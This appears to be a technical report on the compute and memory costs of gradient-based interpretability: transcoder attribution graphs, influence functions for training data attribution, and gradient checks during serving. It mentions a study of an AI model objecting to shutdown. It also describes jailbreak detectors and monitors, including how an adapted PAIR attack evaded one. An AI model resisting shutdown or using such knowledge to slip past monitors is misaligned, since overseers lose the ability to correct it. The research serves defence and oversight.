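Open-source transcoders are now available for some larger models. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer ones for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 32 H200 GPUs, with the loss levelling off after about 4,000 steps.

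### Tracing the causes of one feature

To build a graph, the software runs the prompt and records every attention weight and normalisation factor. It then treats these as constants, and it stops gradients at the MLP outputs because the transcoder's features take the MLPs' place. The remaining routes between features are linear: additions to the residual stream, and values that attention moves between positions using the fixed attention weights.

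A feature's input is therefore an exact sum of contributions. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.5 from a Texas feature, 0.6 from the token "capital", −0.4 from a feature for another city and 0.3 from computation the transcoder did not capture. Its input before the activation threshold is 2.0, and the four numbers are the weights of its incoming edges.

The software needs only one backward pass from the feature's encoder to compute all these edges. The pass returns a gradient for every earlier layer and position. For each earlier feature, the software takes the dot product of these gradients with that feature's decoders, then multiplies by that feature's activation. The results form one row of a Jacobian between features.

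In Haiku, an average of 235 features were active on each token. At the same rate, a 1,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 70B would have 235,000 active features. Running an ordinary activation-only backward pass for each one would take about three hours on eight GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second. But the gradients for an attribution graph skip the MLPs and the query and key matrices, which leaves less than a tenth of the arithmetic, so well-optimised software might need only about 16 minutes.

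The total grows with the square of prompt length, as it does for activation patching at every position. The table of edges grows at the same rate, and would take 110 GB for 235,000 features at two bytes per entry.

Like the detached Jacobian, a graph with frozen attention can't show why the model attended to particular tokens, which for some prompts is the main thing a researcher wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Some newer tools also trace attention. The interpretability website Neuronpedia (2026) added one of them, from the research group OpenMOSS, to its graph generator.

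### Choosing which features to trace

Most active features have little effect on the output, so the software can save passes by starting from the likely next tokens and working backwards through the most influential features. To measure influence, it takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

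A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

For example, suppose "Austin" gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q, and P gets half of its input from Q. Q's influence is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, higher than P's 0.6 even though Q has the weaker direct edge. The software recalculates these scores as it adds nodes and stops after tracing a set number of features. By default, the circuit-tracer library traces at most 7,500, which would reduce the 16 minutes for Llama to about 30 seconds. The software can miss a feature whose importance only becomes clear through an untraced node.

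Pruning happens after the passes, so it makes the graph easier to read but doesn't save compute. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes, and a person has to label them and group similar ones.

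### Reported times and memory

Measured times are again much longer than expected from the operation count. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100, using a Gemma 3 model and the limit of 7,500 features. That is at least 0.16 seconds per feature. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in a diffusion model, allows up to 1,000 backward passes per graph and takes about 40 minutes, or about 2.4 seconds per pass if all 1,000 are used.

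The circuit-tracer library runs 256 backward passes at a time by default. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also batches its backward passes when building graphs of hidden states. It skips targets with low relevance too, which, unlike batching, reduces the arithmetic.

Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. They tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It can run on a single GPU because it keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so the model and transcoders together take up little more GPU memory than the model alone. Loading from disk takes time, however, and more GPU memory generally makes tracing faster.

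### How much of the model the graph explains

The strictest test replaces all the MLPs with the transcoder and runs the model without correction. With 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues' replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% probability, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

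Larger models seem harder to approximate with a transcoder. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

Error nodes correct this mismatch. At each layer and position, the software measures the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's approximation, then adds it back as a constant. The corrected model's output matches the original exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is. But an error node has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

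Two scores measure how much the error nodes account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while per-layer transcoders had 0.37 and 0.78. Draye and colleagues report higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, but these are small models.

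The method fails on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused. In a companion paper on Haiku, the same team said graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes often block important paths.

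A high score doesn't show that the transcoder works the same way as the model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. When they changed an internal state in both the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged more in later layers.

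Another risk of cross-layer transcoders is that the design that makes graphs shorter can also remove steps the model takes. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, a feature for A can write directly to the layers that hold B and C. Training penalises active features, so it can favour this shortcut over representing each step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates this in a toy model whose true steps are known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a deep chain of steps with a sum of shallow ones. Preliminary evidence suggests that this can also happen in real language models.

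### Graphs without transcoders

The most direct way to avoid training a separate model is to use the original model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of learned features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this approach much faster. It scores every neuron with one backward pass from the sum of the five highest logits, using gradient rules based on relevance propagation. It keeps neurons whose score is above 0.5% of that sum and computes edges only between those. It traced 10,000 addition prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100 GPUs, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt. Arora and colleagues also ran it on Qwen3 32B. The prompts were short. As with attribution patching, a single score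 can miss neurons whose effects cancel.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) revisited this comparison in October in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons, about 50 per token, and trained a d × d matrix to correct the resulting MLP output. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with transcoders, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. For Llama 3.1 70B, one such matrix per layer would add up to 5.4 billion parameters in total, compared with 10 trillion for the cross-layer transcoder.

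Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. In many of the 13 open-source transcoders they examined, these near-copies made up over half of all feature activations in late layers. Only the near-copies reappeared consistently when training started from a different random seed, which makes it doubtful that the other features correspond to real parts of the model's computation.

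Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 features were active per token, though another common type of transcoder didn't. Transcoders also represent specific concepts better. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best-matching neuron did so for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%, so transcoders may have a smaller advantage in models of this type.

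## Attributing an output to training data

An attribution graph can show that a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" by way of Texas, but not where in its training data it learned that Austin is the capital. Training data attribution scores training examples by how much each contributed to an output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-scoring texts merely shared short strings of words with the dialogue. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-scoring text was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew suspects that the onboard computer is lonely.

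### The influence function

The exact way to measure an example's contribution is to train the model again without it. An influence function estimates the effect of a very small change in the example's weight instead:

influence = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_t

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to all the model's weights, and g_q is the same gradient for the query, the output to be explained. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

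The formula follows from the gradient of the total loss being close to zero at the end of training. Increasing one example's weight in the loss by a small ε shifts the best parameters by −εH⁻¹g_t. The query's loss then changes by −ε g_qᵀH⁻¹g_t, so a positive score means that the example makes the output more likely.

The Hessian can change the ranking of training examples. In a model with two weights, suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products with the query are 3 and 1. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature gives influences of 0.3 and 1. The first example now ranks lower because its gradient lies along a weight that can't move far without sharply raising the loss on the rest of the data.

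### Storage for a million examples

Unlike most of the methods in earlier sections, influence functions need weight gradients, with a separate gradient for each training example. In 16-bit precision, each gradient for Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 GB, so storing them for a million examples would take 140 petabytes.

Computing the gradients is less of an obstacle than storing them. A million examples of 512 tokens each take about 150 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second. But a million examples is a tiny part of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta trained on, and computing gradients for the whole corpus takes as much compute as the original training. If a developer increases the training data in proportion to the model's size, both the compute and the storage grow with the square of the parameter count.

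The gradient of a weight matrix can be stored in less space and rebuilt exactly from two vectors per token, the matrix's input and the gradient at its output. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for this kind of attribution, keeps these vectors whenever they are smaller than the matrix. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, they are smaller when the example has fewer than 4,096 tokens. A 512-token example on Llama then takes 13 GB, but a million such examples still take 13 petabytes, so any practical method has to discard some information.

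### Factored curvature

The Hessian of a 70-billion-parameter model has 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, so nobody can build it. Older methods found H⁻¹g_q with an iterative solver, which could take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much compute as a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation, EK-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately, ignoring their interactions. It describes the curvature for each weight matrix with two smaller matrices. One records how the entries of the input vary together, and the other records how the gradients at the output do. For an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix, these two matrices have 134 million entries in total, compared with 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for the exact curvature. A second pass over the data then corrects the size of the curvature along the directions they identify. EK-FAC also assumes that a weight matrix's inputs and output gradients vary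 independently of each other.

The factors are still big when the MLPs are wide. Llama's MLPs have an inner width of 28,672, so one factor has 822 million entries. The factors for the whole model have about 246 billion entries, 3.5 times the number of parameters.

EK-FAC also leaves the training gradients uncompressed, so the software must recompute them for every batch of queries. Grosse and colleagues shared that work among dozens of queries at a time. They also tried selecting only texts that share distinctive words with the query, though this can remove the abstract matches that made the 52-billion-parameter results interesting. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and think they probably missed more influential texts.

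### Random projection

Projection methods compute the training gradients once, compress them and store them in an index for later queries. TRAK (2023) multiplies the whole gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to a few thousand numbers. LoGra (2024) compresses the gradient of each weight matrix along both dimensions, for example to 64 × 64, without ever building the full gradient. At that size, the compressed gradients for Llama take 4.6 MB per example, or 4.6 TB for a million examples.

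The compressed dot products are right on average but noisy, like random-vector estimates of a Jacobian. Keeping more values reduces the noise but enlarges both the index and the curvature matrix, and the matrix grows with the square of the number of values kept.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduce both costs. They approximate each compressed gradient by the product of two vectors, which turns 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers into 128, and they keep only the strongest directions of the curvature. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small on 233,000 training sequences. Fidelity is the rank correlation between predicted outputs and those of models retrained on random halves of the data. (A GiB is 1.07 GB.)

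| Method | Stored | Time for 487 queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGra, large index | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| The same index without curvature | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
| LoRIF, large index | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoGra, small index | 36 GiB | 16 seconds | 0.14 |
| LoRIF, small index | 4 GiB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |

Curvature accounts for most of the fidelity here, and a smaller index loses more than half of it.

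Li and colleagues also built indexes for Apertus-70B, an open-weight model, covering 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of up to 512 tokens. This took 180 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 360 to 400 GPU-hours. The earlier rate of 150 GPU-hours per million examples would give about 570. The measured time is probably lower because some examples were shorter than 512 tokens and because this kind of projection doesn't need the full weight gradients. The indexes took up 334 to 1,815 GiB, and a batch of 1,000 queries took 4 to 18 minutes.

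These were only the fine-tuning examples. At the same rate, indexing 15 trillion pretraining tokens would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours, and even the fastest index would take 20 days to answer one batch of queries.

### Fewer weights

Differentiating only some of the weights also reduces compute. Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests this choice on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out the attention weights, which were a quarter of those analysed, cut scoring time by 26% and lowered accuracy from 0.61 to 0.52. In Llama, attention has only about 18% of the layer weights, so the saving would be smaller.

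Taking gradients only for an adapter saves far more space. Adapters are small matrices that developers add to a model and train in place of its own weights. An adapter with 130 million parameters has a gradient of 260 MB, but that gradient carries information only about the fine-tuning data, so it can't be used to trace what the model learned in pretraining.

### Forward-only estimates

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) moves the backward passes out of the query stage. For each training example, the method briefly continues training twice, once with the example weighted slightly up and once with it weighted slightly down, and stores the two weight changes. To score a query, it runs the query through both versions of the model and compares the outputs. The estimate approaches the influence function as the number of simulated steps grows.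 In the paper's tests, accuracy rose steeply up to about 200 steps.

Ma and Nyarko's method needs two forward passes for every training example or data source it scores, so scoring 1,000 sources takes 2,000 forward passes per query. They argue that even one backward pass per user query would be prohibitive in deployment, but a full backward pass takes about as much compute as their method uses to score a single source. Each stored change is also as large as the model unless the software compresses it. The method might suit a company that pays royalties to a handful of publishers, but they tested it only on an image classifier with 110,000 parameters.

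*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that needs no index. It trains the model briefly towards the generated text and, separately, away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. Without an index, every query requires two forward passes over all the candidates, which takes about 100 GPU-hours for a million 512-token examples on Llama.

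### Speed and memory up to 110 billion parameters

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published the widest set of measurements by model size. They timed several libraries on Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs with 141 GB each and training sequences of 512 tokens. The table compares their own library, which ran EK-FAC on gradients projected to 64 × 64, with a library called Bergson, which ran EK-FAC at full dimension. They measured memory separately, at a batch size of one.

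| Parameters | Projected, sequences per second | Full, sequences per second | Projected, memory | Full, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 2.9 | 2.4 GB | 12.7 GB |
| 3 billion | 116 | 1.0 | 12.9 GB | 90.8 GB |
| 7 billion | 84 | 0.5 | 28.5 GB | 440 GB |
| 14 billion | 39 | Out of memory | 55 GB | Out of memory |
| 32 billion | 16 | Out of memory | 122 GB | Out of memory |
| 72 billion | 7.2 | Out of memory | 324 GB | Out of memory |
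| 110 billion | 5.6 | Out of memory | 476 GB | Out of memory |

Another full-dimensional library, Kronfluence, ran out of memory at 7 billion parameters. Some of the speed gap comes from the software rather than the projection, but one would expect the memory failures because the factors outnumber the model's parameters.

With projection, speed falls roughly in proportion to model size once the GPUs are busy. The largest model is 15 times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model and ran at a fifteenth of its speed. At the 72-billion-parameter model's speed, a million sequences would take 39 hours.

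Liu and colleagues measured fidelity in a separate experiment on one B200 GPU. They trained three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, each time leaving out a different sequence. The table gives the time to score 64 queries and the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the measured changes in loss.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
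|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70, 15 seconds | 0.42, 50 seconds | 0.30, 126 seconds |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66, 17 seconds | 0.43, 447 seconds | 0.40, 3,444 seconds |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer | 0.76, 28 seconds | 0.64, 103 seconds | 0.63, 170 seconds |
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.85, 1,137 seconds | Out of memory | Out of memory |

On the largest model, full EK-FAC took 27 times as long as the projected version and did modestly better. AdamW-influence, using random samples of the weights, did better than full EK-FAC in a twentieth of the time. It tracks each example's effect through the later training steps, so it needs records of the optimiser's state during training. The training run had only 16 steps, so the result may not carry over to real pretraining runs, which have many more.

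### Hours per method and the accuracy of cheaper choices

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues tested which design choices affect attribution accuracy. They fine-tuned adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. One task used functions that always return the same value, with or without decoy documents that copied the wording of the queries. Another used rules for sorting objects.

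Standard scoring did badly. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK recovered fell from 0.88 to 0.07, and the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When decoys were included, no gradient method averaged above 0.2.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The usual loss for a token with probability p, −log p, has a gradient equal to (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, that factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds version. A model that has learned a fact well predicts its key word confidently, so the most informative token adds almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, rather than all of them.

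The table shows the average share of the right documents that each method recovered after these changes. Times are for 5,000 documents and 200 queries on one A100 GPU. Methods listed with the same time ran in a single job, which covered both losses.

| Method | Hours | Functions | With decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dot product of full gradients | 39 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
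| LoGra | 6.6 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| LoGra's projection without curvature | 6.6 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Keyword search | Seconds | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK compresses all the layers together and so cannot score individual tokens. Its row uses log-odds over the whole document.

Dropping the curvature barely reduced accuracy on the functions, and projection reduced it only a little. On the sorting rules, both shortcuts reduced accuracy a lot. The contrast with the GPT-2 results, where curvature mattered greatly, suggests that the right shortcut depends on the task.

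Time grew roughly linearly with the number of documents, by 0.5 GPU-hours per 1,000 documents for TRAK and 7.7 for the EK-FAC job. At that rate, the EK-FAC job would take 7,700 GPU-hours for a million documents, even though the model is small and the job computed gradients only for its adapters. In a run on 2,500 documents, fitting the curvature took only 174 of the 1,286 minutes, and the software spent most of the rest scoring documents one gradient at a time.

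Keyword search did so well partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words. Yu and colleagues also ran a test in which shared words give no advantage. They removed 11,522 of 1.56 million training examples, retrained a 300-million-parameter model and measured how far accuracy fell on 50 facts. Removing keyword search's choices lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, although they included 76% of the examples that state the facts. Removing EK-FAC's choices lowered it by 30 points with the usual loss and 46 with both changes. For TRAK, switching to log-odds increased the drop from 8 points to 40. Keyword search finds texts that state a fact, but the model's answer often depends on other texts.

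### Checking scores by retraining

Retraining is the standard test of an attribution method, but it is feasible only for small models. Li and colleagues' fidelity score for GPT-2 required training 500 models, five on each of 100 random halves of the data. Training Llama 3.1 70B once takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, so 500 runs on the full data would take over 2 billion GPU-hours.

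Retraining a model once without an example isn't enough to measure that example's effect, because random variation between runs can hide it. When Yu and colleagues retrained their model with nothing removed, it got only 86% of the 50 facts that the original had gotten right. Ma and Nyarko's scores correlated at 0.49 with the effects of removing random subsets, but at only 0.02 with the effects of removing single examples.

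For 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues replaced retraining with a single training step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On GPT-2, this test agreed well with retraining, but it measures whether the examples would help the finished model, not whether they shaped it during training.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the influence function. For neural networks, it matches the results of retraining poorly and is better understood as predicting a small adjustment near the final weights. They expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. A high score for a pretraining document is therefore a lead to investigate, and nobody can currently confirm it on a frontier model.

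### Offline and live use

Tracing a fault to fine-tuning data is the most practical use because the datasets are relatively small, one index can be reused for many queries, and an investigator can check the result by removing the suspect examples and fine-tuning again. For example, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces a loss of safety to particular training documents using compressed gradients, storing 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024.

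Attribution can also run during training, which already requires a backward pass. Liu and colleagues scored the examples in each batch while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and dropped the least useful half. Each step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89, and the model performed better on the target task.

Live use with customers is much harder to justify. Each answer would need its own weight gradient and a search through the whole index. On Apertus-70B, the fastest search took nearly four minutes for 1,000 queries. Searching for one answer might not be much faster, because loading the stored gradients can take most of the time (96% for LoGra on GPT-2). A company could instead collect flagged answers and process them overnight. The delay would matter little, because a list of training documents helps explain where a behaviour came from but doesn't determine whether a monitor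 should block the answer.

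## The added cost of running gradients while a model is in use

A developer can wait overnight for an answer to be traced to training data, but may want other gradient methods to run while a model is answering users or carrying out tasks for them. Serving software, which runs a model for its users, is designed for forward passes only. The resources a gradient takes in practice therefore depend on that software as well as on the operation count.

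### How a server produces an answer

To answer a request, a server first runs all the prompt's tokens through each layer together, so it uses each weight it loads from memory for the whole prompt. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the previous ones. Even with a key-value cache, it has to load all the weights again for every new token.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, therefore limits the speed of generation. An H100 GPU reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so eight of them need at least 5.2 milliseconds to read Llama 3.1 70B's 140 GB of weights once. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.04 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. With a single user, the GPUs would spend over 99% of their time waiting for memory. Processing a 1,000-token prompt would take 44 milliseconds, and generating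 a 1,000-token answer would take over five seconds.

Servers reduce this waste by batching, or generating for many users at once, so that each loaded weight is used for all of them. In *Probe before You Talk* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in language models, Llama 3.1 8B took 2.78 seconds to generate ten outputs one after another and 0.67 seconds to generate them as a batch.

Batching has limits, because the GPUs must also read every conversation's cached keys and values. With 32 conversations averaging 1,500 tokens, each step on Llama 3.1 70B takes at least 5.8 milliseconds, or 0.18 milliseconds per token. That is still about four times as long as processing a prompt token.

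### Obstacles to a backward pass

A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, which a server discards immediately. Keeping them would take about 68 times as much memory per token as the key-value cache, so far fewer conversations would fit in memory. The alternative is to run the text through the model again. A developer has to do one or the other, so the obstacle is fundamental, but rerunning the text adds only one forward pass.

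The other obstacles to running the pass are mostly matters of engineering:

- **Compressed weights.** Many servers store weights in eight or four bits. A backward pass can multiply by the same rounded weights, but it needs software for that multiplication, and fast serving code often covers only the forward direction. Sun and colleagues computed gradients through a four-bit model, and Golden computed Jacobians for a four-bit Llama 3.3 70B. If the server also rounds activations, the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the software has to ignore that step in the backward pass.
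- **Fused kernels.** A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and serving engines combine many operations into one kernel. Automatic differentiation cannot see inside it, so someone has to write its backward version by hand. Training software already has one for standard attention, but kernels written for serving often lack one.
- **Models split over many chips.** The GPUs exchange partial results at each layer, and a backward pass has to make similar exchanges in reverse order. Training does this routinely, and Liu and colleagues computed gradients for a 110-billion-parameter model on four GPUs.
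- **Scheduling.** A forward and backward pass over 10,000 tokens takes about one second on the eight GPUs. The server could run about 180 generation steps in that time, so every other user's answer would freeze. Splitting the backward pass into smaller pieces, or moving it to another machine, avoids this.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a backward pass works through the selected experts, but the selection changes in jumps, so the gradient carries no information about what a different expert would have done. Better software can't remove that limit. Small rounding differences can also change which experts are selected when the text is rerun, unless the server records the original selection and reuses it.

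### Rereading finished transcripts

The simplest way to avoid most of these obstacles is to leave the serving software unchanged and send finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model that runs on software that supports gradients. Because this copy has the whole text, it can process the answer's tokens in parallel instead of generating them again.

Suppose a developer rereads a share f of transcripts and runs k activation-only backward passes on each. A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the extra compute, as a multiple of the original forward-pass compute, is

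f(1 + k).

If the developer rereads 1% of transcripts (f = 1%) and computes one gradient for each, the extra compute is 0.01 × 2, or 2% of the original. A full Jacobian needs one forward pass and 8,192 backward passes per transcript, so the extra compute is 0.01 × 8,193, or about 82 times the original. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes per transcript, which doubles total compute.

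The table applies the same reasoning to other methods on Llama 3.1 70B, using the pass counts from earlier sections.

| Method | Forward-pass equivalents per transcript | Extra compute at f = 1% | Share of transcripts for 2% extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation-only gradient | 2 | 2% | 1 in 100 |
| One gradient for all weights | 3 | 3% | 1 in 150 |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 3% | 1 in 150 |
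| AtP\* with both corrections | Up to 85 | 85% | 1 in 4,250 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 100% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Attribution graph, 7,500 features | About 700 | 7 times | 1 in 35,000 |
| Full Jacobian | 8,193 | 82 times | 1 in 410,000 |

These figures apply to fairly short transcripts, with enough memory to store the activations. At 128,000 tokens, the backward pass needs more compute because of attention, and one gradient on 1% of transcripts adds 2.8% to compute. If memory is short, activation checkpointing adds another 1%.

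Rereading adds proportionally less GPU time than operations, because it uses the chips more efficiently than generation does. For a 1,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer, served in the batch of 32 described above, reading the prompt takes 44 milliseconds of the eight GPUs' time and writing the answer takes 182, for a total of about 226. Rereading all 2,000 tokens with one gradient takes 175 milliseconds. At f = 1%, that adds about 0.8% to GPU time, so one rereading server could keep up with roughly 130 serving ones.

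The same adjustment lowers the figure for the full Jacobian from 82 times to about 32 times, which is still far too high. The advantage also shrinks for requests with long prompts and short answers, because the server then spends most of its time processing the prompt.

### Delay and expense

How long a method takes depends on more than its total compute, so even a method that takes little compute can be too slow. For example, a developer could spread the 50 steps of integrated gradients over 50 servers and finish in about the time of one step, using the same total compute.

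*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compares batched and single-request times for a small model that checks retrieved documents for hidden instructions without using gradients. The model took 37 milliseconds per item in batches of 32. A single request took 404 milliseconds, mostly because the model writes about 36 words of reasoning before its verdict. Switching to vLLM, a serving engine, cut this to 293 milliseconds, still well above the target of 100.

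A gradient check doesn't have to generate any tokens, so its delay depends mainly on the length of the text. One forward and one backward pass through Llama 3.1 70B take the eight GPUs about 0.09 seconds at 1,000 tokens, 1 second at 10,000 and 35 seconds at 128,000.

These delays matter when the check has to finish before the model acts, but much less when it only flags transcripts for later review. Sheta and Masoudi (2026) argue in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* for checking before the model produces its first token. When a model can use tools, a single response may run code, write files or call outside services before anyone has checked it.

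A separate machine can reduce the delay by checking the prompt while the model writes its answer. The server holds back the answer, or any action it contains, until the check finishes. Writing 1,000 tokens takes nearly six seconds in the batch of 32, which is more than enough time to compute a gradient on a 10,000-token prompt. A check on a proposed action can't start until the model has written it.

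Repeated checks also take a lot of compute. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and each adds 1,000 tokens to its transcript. Rereading the whole transcript before every action would require processing 5.05 million tokens, about 50 times the length of the final transcript. Caching the earlier text and computing gradients only for the newest tokens would avoid most of this work, but those gradients wouldn't show how earlier text influenced the action.

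### Detectors that use gradients

Researchers have built several detectors that compute or estimate a gradient for each incoming prompt. The early ones look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) paired each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss on that reply with respect to the model's weights. They found that unsafe prompts produce similar gradients on certain rows and columns of the weight matrices. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradient with a stored unsafe gradient on each of those rows and columns, and flags the prompt if the average cosine similarity is above 0.25.

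GradSafe needed only two safe and two unsafe example prompts to set up. With Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.755 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, measured by area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, scored 0.635. GradSafe depends on the model's safety training, though. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that tests for excessive caution, it scored 0.936 with the safety-trained model and 0.574 with the version without that training.

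Xie and colleagues report no timings for GradSafe. By operation count, processing a prompt and running a full backward pass with weight gradients takes three times the compute of processing the prompt alone. Batching is also harder, because an ordinary weight gradient sums contributions from every prompt in the batch, while GradSafe needs a separate gradient for each user's prompt.

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) avoids the backward pass. Its detector samples ten answers to a prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise it nudges the prompt's embeddings in ten random directions, samples ten more answers for each and measures how much the refusal rate changes. A large change suggests a jailbreak. Ten directions are far too few to recover a gradient with thousands of entries, but the detector needs only a rough measure of the gradient's size.

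The full check takes 110 queries. On Vicuna 7B, it raised the average running time from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and memory use from 26 to 42 GB. It caught 74% of attacks and wrongly rejected 3.4% of harmless prompts. The first stage alone caught 30% of attacks, so the gradient stage accounted for most of the detections. But when attackers adapted one method, PAIR, to the check, it caught only 36% of those attacks, down from 69%.

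Later detectors used backward passes again. For *SafeQuant*, Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025) recorded which weights in the last five layers had the largest gradients and trained a classifier on the pattern. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85 on both ToxicChat and XSTest, while GradSafe scored 0.71 on ToxicChat and 0.90 on XSTest. SafeQuant was trained on thousands of labelled prompts, which partly explains its higher score on ToxicChat. Padakandla and colleagues say that SafeQuant may be slower than GradSafe but give no timings.

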